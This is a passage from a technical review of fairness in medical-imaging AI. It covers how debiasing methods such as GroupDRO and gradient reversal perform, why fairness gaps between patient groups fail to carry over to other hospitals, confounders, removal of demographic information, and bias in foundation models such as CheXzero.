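where $y=1$ means that the patient has the disease and $\hat y=0$ that the model finds none. For the label "no finding", the corresponding error is calling a sick patient healthy. The team compared patients over 80 with those aged 18–40, White with Black patients, women with men, and White men with Black women.

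The researchers trained models on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, to predict four labels (no finding, pleural effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart). They trained 3,456 models, one for each combination of four labels, four patient characteristics, six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. The external images came from CheXpert (California), two Maryland collections, PadChest (Spain) and VinDr (Vietnam). The researchers also trained models on photographs of skin and retinas.

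Ordinary training was one of the six methods. The others were resampling, gradient reversal, a version of gradient reversal that takes the diagnosis into account, averaging the network's parameters over training, and GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group $g$ currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\mid g\right]$$

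During training, GroupDRO gives each group a weight and raises it faster for groups with a high loss. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.2, an update with step size 1 changes the weights to 60% and 40%. GroupDRO allows losses in the other groups to rise as long as they stay below the maximum, so the gap between groups can shrink partly because performance drops in a better-served group.

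All models used the same mild flips, rotations and crops. The study therefore tests rebalancing and adversarial training, but not style augmentation.

### Results on the original data

Ordinary models had fairness gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The age gap reached 43 points on retinal photographs, while the gaps on skin photographs were below 2 points.

Models that encoded a characteristic more strongly, as measured by a probe, tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for an enlarged heart and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for a collapsed lung and sex. This fits the idea that the models used these characteristics as shortcuts, but their training settings also differed, which could have affected both encoding and fairness. Brown and colleagues deliberately varied how strongly their networks encoded age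 and found a rank correlation of only 0.22 for effusion on their original data.

Several methods closed gaps between patient groups on MIMIC-CXR. For example, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults, and GroupDRO and gradient reversal could close this gap with a similar AUROC. Resampling helped in some cases. These results are compatible with the proof by Jones and colleagues that removing confounded features cannot improve performance on data like the training set, because the proof concerns overall performance, not differences between groups.

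Fairer models were often worse in other ways. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual disease rates, so that 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the disease. For the "no finding" label, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration error between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. They also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which both account for missed cases and false alarms. Some conflict is unavoidable when disease rates differ between groups, as in the scanner example.

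### Results on external data

Models with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR generally had a higher AUROC on the external images too. Fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of label and characteristic, the fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR and on external data were negatively correlated, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on external data. In three more, the correlation was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race to 0.98 for effusion and age.

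A gap can appear at a new hospital even if there was none before, because the change of hospital may affect one group more than the other:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\Delta_{\text{home}}+(\text{change for }a)-(\text{change for }b)$$

One model trained on CheXpert labeled sick women and sick men "no finding" at practically the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of about 3 points.

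Developers usually have to choose a model before they have images from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight selection rules that use only the original data. They first discarded models whose AUROC was much lower than that of the best ordinary model, then compared each rule's choice with the model that was fairest on the external data. The best rule across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and characteristic was to choose the model from which a probe predicted the characteristic least accurately. This worked better than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap on the original data. When the team instead picked the model that was fairest on the original data for each training method, gradient reversal gave the smallest average gap on the external data.

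The paper reports p-values as small as $10^{-117}$ for these comparisons. These values evidently come from the 1,000 random resamples of the results, since comparing 42 settings couldn't produce them. Drawing more resamples would make them smaller still, so they are poor evidence that the same rule would perform best at other hospitals.

Encoding predicts fairness at new hospitals better than fairness at the original hospital does, possibly because the fairness gap is a noisier measure. The gap depends on errors among sick patients in two groups, whereas a probe can use every patient. When many models are compared, the one with the smallest gap will often have achieved it by chance.

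### Why fairness fails to transfer

Suppose the decision threshold stays the same and, among patients with the same diagnosis and characteristic, images look the same at both hospitals:

$$P_{\text{home}}(x\mid y,a)=P_{\text{new}}(x\mid y,a)$$

Each group's error rates then stay the same even if disease rates change, and so does the fairness gap. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* confirms this on tabular data. As the difference in outcome rates between groups widened, a model trained for conditional independence kept its difference in error rates at 3–5 points. Training for marginal independence is meant to eliminate the difference in positive predictions between groups, but that difference grew from 2 to 19 points.

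Real hospitals differ in more than disease rates. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions using cases from 17 sites in two US states. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on US test cases and 12.86 points on cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, and the rates of some conditions differed between the two countries' cases even after adjustment for age and sex. The images also differed between the two countries for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one condition in older women, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia.

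The same study gives an example of a correction that backfired. The model used intensive-care records, not images, to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. Adjusting its predictions to equalise error rates between age groups reduced the accuracy gap from 7 to 0.8 points in general intensive-care units, but increased it from about 7 to 11.4 points in specialised cardiac units.

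The choice of threshold can add to the problem. Yang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, which depends on how common the disease is. The share of images with a collapsed lung ranged from 0.3% in PadChest to 28.4% in one of the Maryland collections. Suppose the scores of diseased patients average 1.5 in one group and 1.0 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At a threshold of 0, the model misses 7% of cases in the first group and 16% in the second, a gap of 9 points. With the same model and patients, a threshold of 1.25 misses 40% and 60%, a gap of 20 points.

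Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where developers intend to use the model. Even a small sample can show which of these differences are present.

### Redundant confounders

A model can also fail at a new hospital because the developers removed only one of several confounders. If the text marker and the sharpness of an X-ray both identify the hospital, a model that can no longer use the marker can get the same information from the sharpness, so its reliance on the hospital may not fall at all. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut in everyday photographs increased its reliance on others.

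*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that removing a shortcut can harm some groups even if the model does not rely more on anything else. The proof uses a linear model whose cues err independently, so the model adds up their log-odds. If the disease signs point to the right answer 80% of the time, the scanner 90% and the presence of a chest drain 75%, their weights are about 1.4, 2.2 and 1.1. The table gives the total score for diseased patients whose disease signs are visible. A positive score means a correct diagnosis.

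| Cues that suggest disease | No correction | Model ignores drains | Model ignores scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and drain | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Scanner only | 2.5 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Drain only | 0.3 | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Neither | −1.9 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

Without correction, the model is right about patients with a drain who were imaged on the "healthy" scanner, because the drain helps outweigh the effect of the scanner. Once the model ignores drains, it misclassifies these patients, who may be rare at the original hospital but common at another.

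The worst score in each column never falls when the model ignores another confounder. Developers also don't have to remove every confounder. In this example, the model only needs to ignore the scanner, because the disease signs then outweigh the drain. Developers who can address only some confounders should therefore start with the strongest. Alavi's experiments with deep networks on synthetic and real photographs agreed with these predictions but did not include medical images.

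### Whether to remove demographic information

Sex, age and ancestry can help with diagnosis, so removing information about them from a model may harm patients. Sex, for instance, is a causal factor in breast cancer. Yang and colleagues argue that in such cases a model's reliance on the characteristic should match its causal effect. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* adds that a representation may reveal a patient's group only because signs of disease are more common in that group. Removing everything that reveals the group would then remove those signs too.

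That study tested the objection on CheXpert X-rays after removing half of the women with the disease to make it less common among women. It compared ordinary training with methods that enforce marginal or conditional independence from sex.

| Disease and training | AUROC | AUROC of sex probe | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary | 84% | 98% | 10 points | 0.09 |
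| Fluid in the lungs, marginal | 83% | 62% | 5 points | 0.80 |
| Fluid in the lungs, conditional | 83% | 60% | 2 points | 0.58 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 85% | 98% | 9 points | 0.19 |
| Enlarged heart, marginal | 84% | 64% | 5 points | 0.96 |
| Enlarged heart, conditional | 84% | 62% | 1 point | 0.74 |

The calibration gap is the difference, in log-odds, between the corrections that women's and men's predictions need. A gap of 0.80 means the predicted odds of disease are off by a factor of 2.2 for one sex relative to the other. With ordinary training, the factor is 1.1.

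The paper argues that enforcing marginal independence creates unequal error rates. The gap in error rates rose from 5 to 31 points on one tabular dataset, but on the X-rays it fell by about half, and AUROC fell by only one point. The probes could still partly predict sex, so the methods had removed only some of the information. The paper accepts that ordinary models encode sex more strongly than they need to, and that reducing this can help. Its X-ray results support partial removal, especially conditional removal, more than its overall argument might suggest.

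The loss of calibration depends on where the model is used. The test images had the same artificial difference in disease rates as the training images. At a hospital without that difference, a model that relied on it would be the badly calibrated one.

If the difference in disease rates is real, a hospital can add it back after the model has made its prediction. Suppose a model gives a risk $r$ that is correct when a fraction $\pi$ of patients have the disease. For a group with disease rate $\pi^*$, the corrected risk is

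$$r^*=\frac{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\,r}{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\,r+\frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}.$$

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* uses this formula in the other direction, to treat groups with different disease rates equally. If the model was calibrated on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 31% in a group where 10% have the disease, and 63% where 30% do. The hospital then uses its own disease rates instead of those in the training data.

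This answers the objection only if the disease looks the same in both groups. If it looks different in older patients, the model may need the patient's age to interpret the image, and no later correction can replace that information. Yang and colleagues let whoever deploys the model decide whether to use such information.

### Foundation models

Vision-language models learn from images and their accompanying reports instead of disease labels, so they might avoid some of the biases in those labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CheXzero, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR images and reports. On 666 CheXpert X-rays, CheXzero had AUROCs of 92–94% for three findings, comparable to or better than board-certified radiologists, but its fairness gaps were larger than the radiologists' for all three.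 The comparison by race is uncertain because Black patients account for only about 5% of CheXpert images, or perhaps 36 of the 666.

On PadChest, the team examined 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the oldest and youngest adults exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, but only 163 images showed one, and probably very few of those were of the youngest adults.

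The team also compared CheXzero with a conventional network trained on disease labels. Both had an AUROC of about 85% for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR. CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps there, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the four external collections, so fairness on MIMIC-CXR was again a poor predictor of fairness elsewhere. Adding the patient's characteristics to the text prompt reduced the gaps for some findings but not for pneumonia.

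Later foundation models still rely on confounders. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* extends its chest-drain experiment to small classifiers trained on two frozen medical models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. AUROC was about 90% for both on images that followed the training pattern, but on images that reversed it, AUROC was only 57% for MedSigLIP and 64% for MedImageInsight. Recalibrating patients with and without drains separately raised AUROC on the reversed images to 87% and 89%, but lowered it to 76% and 73% on images that followed the pattern. The correction apparently went too far and favoured the reversed images.

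Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tried to remove sex, race and age from the features of frozen models with a linear method, then measured how often classifiers trained on CheXpert called sick patients healthy. With BiomedCLIP, the gap in this rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points, while AUROC fell by about 2 points. For patients aged 80 or over, the gap changed direction, from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them. With RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on X-rays, the gap for the youngest group fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

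A small neural network could still predict sex from the corrected RAD-DINO features with an AUROC of 99%, so the removal was incomplete. Askari and Golnari also trained classifiers on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, where the pattern of gaps was different, but they tried the removal only on CheXpert. Their results therefore don't show whether the correction would carry over to another hospital.

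### Tests at several hospitals and on new patients

Yang and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial training at multiple hospitals, and several of the augmentation studies described earlier also used images from other hospitals. *FairGen* (2026) added generated images to the training data and tested the resulting classifiers on three external collections of skin photographs, brain MRIs and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was competitive with other methods, but fairness improved on some measures and worsened on others. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tested its method on a single dataset and left other sites for future work.

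All of these tests used images that hospitals had already collected. In a prospective test, researchers freeze the model, then evaluate it on new patients as they arrive, which also captures changes in equipment and patient mix. *FairGen* describes its external results as benchmark evidence, not prospective clinical validation.

A review of a neighbouring field suggests that such tests are uncommon. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested their model at a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven checked fairness between groups of mothers, and five of these found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. None of the studies reported a prospectively validated method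 for reducing such gaps.
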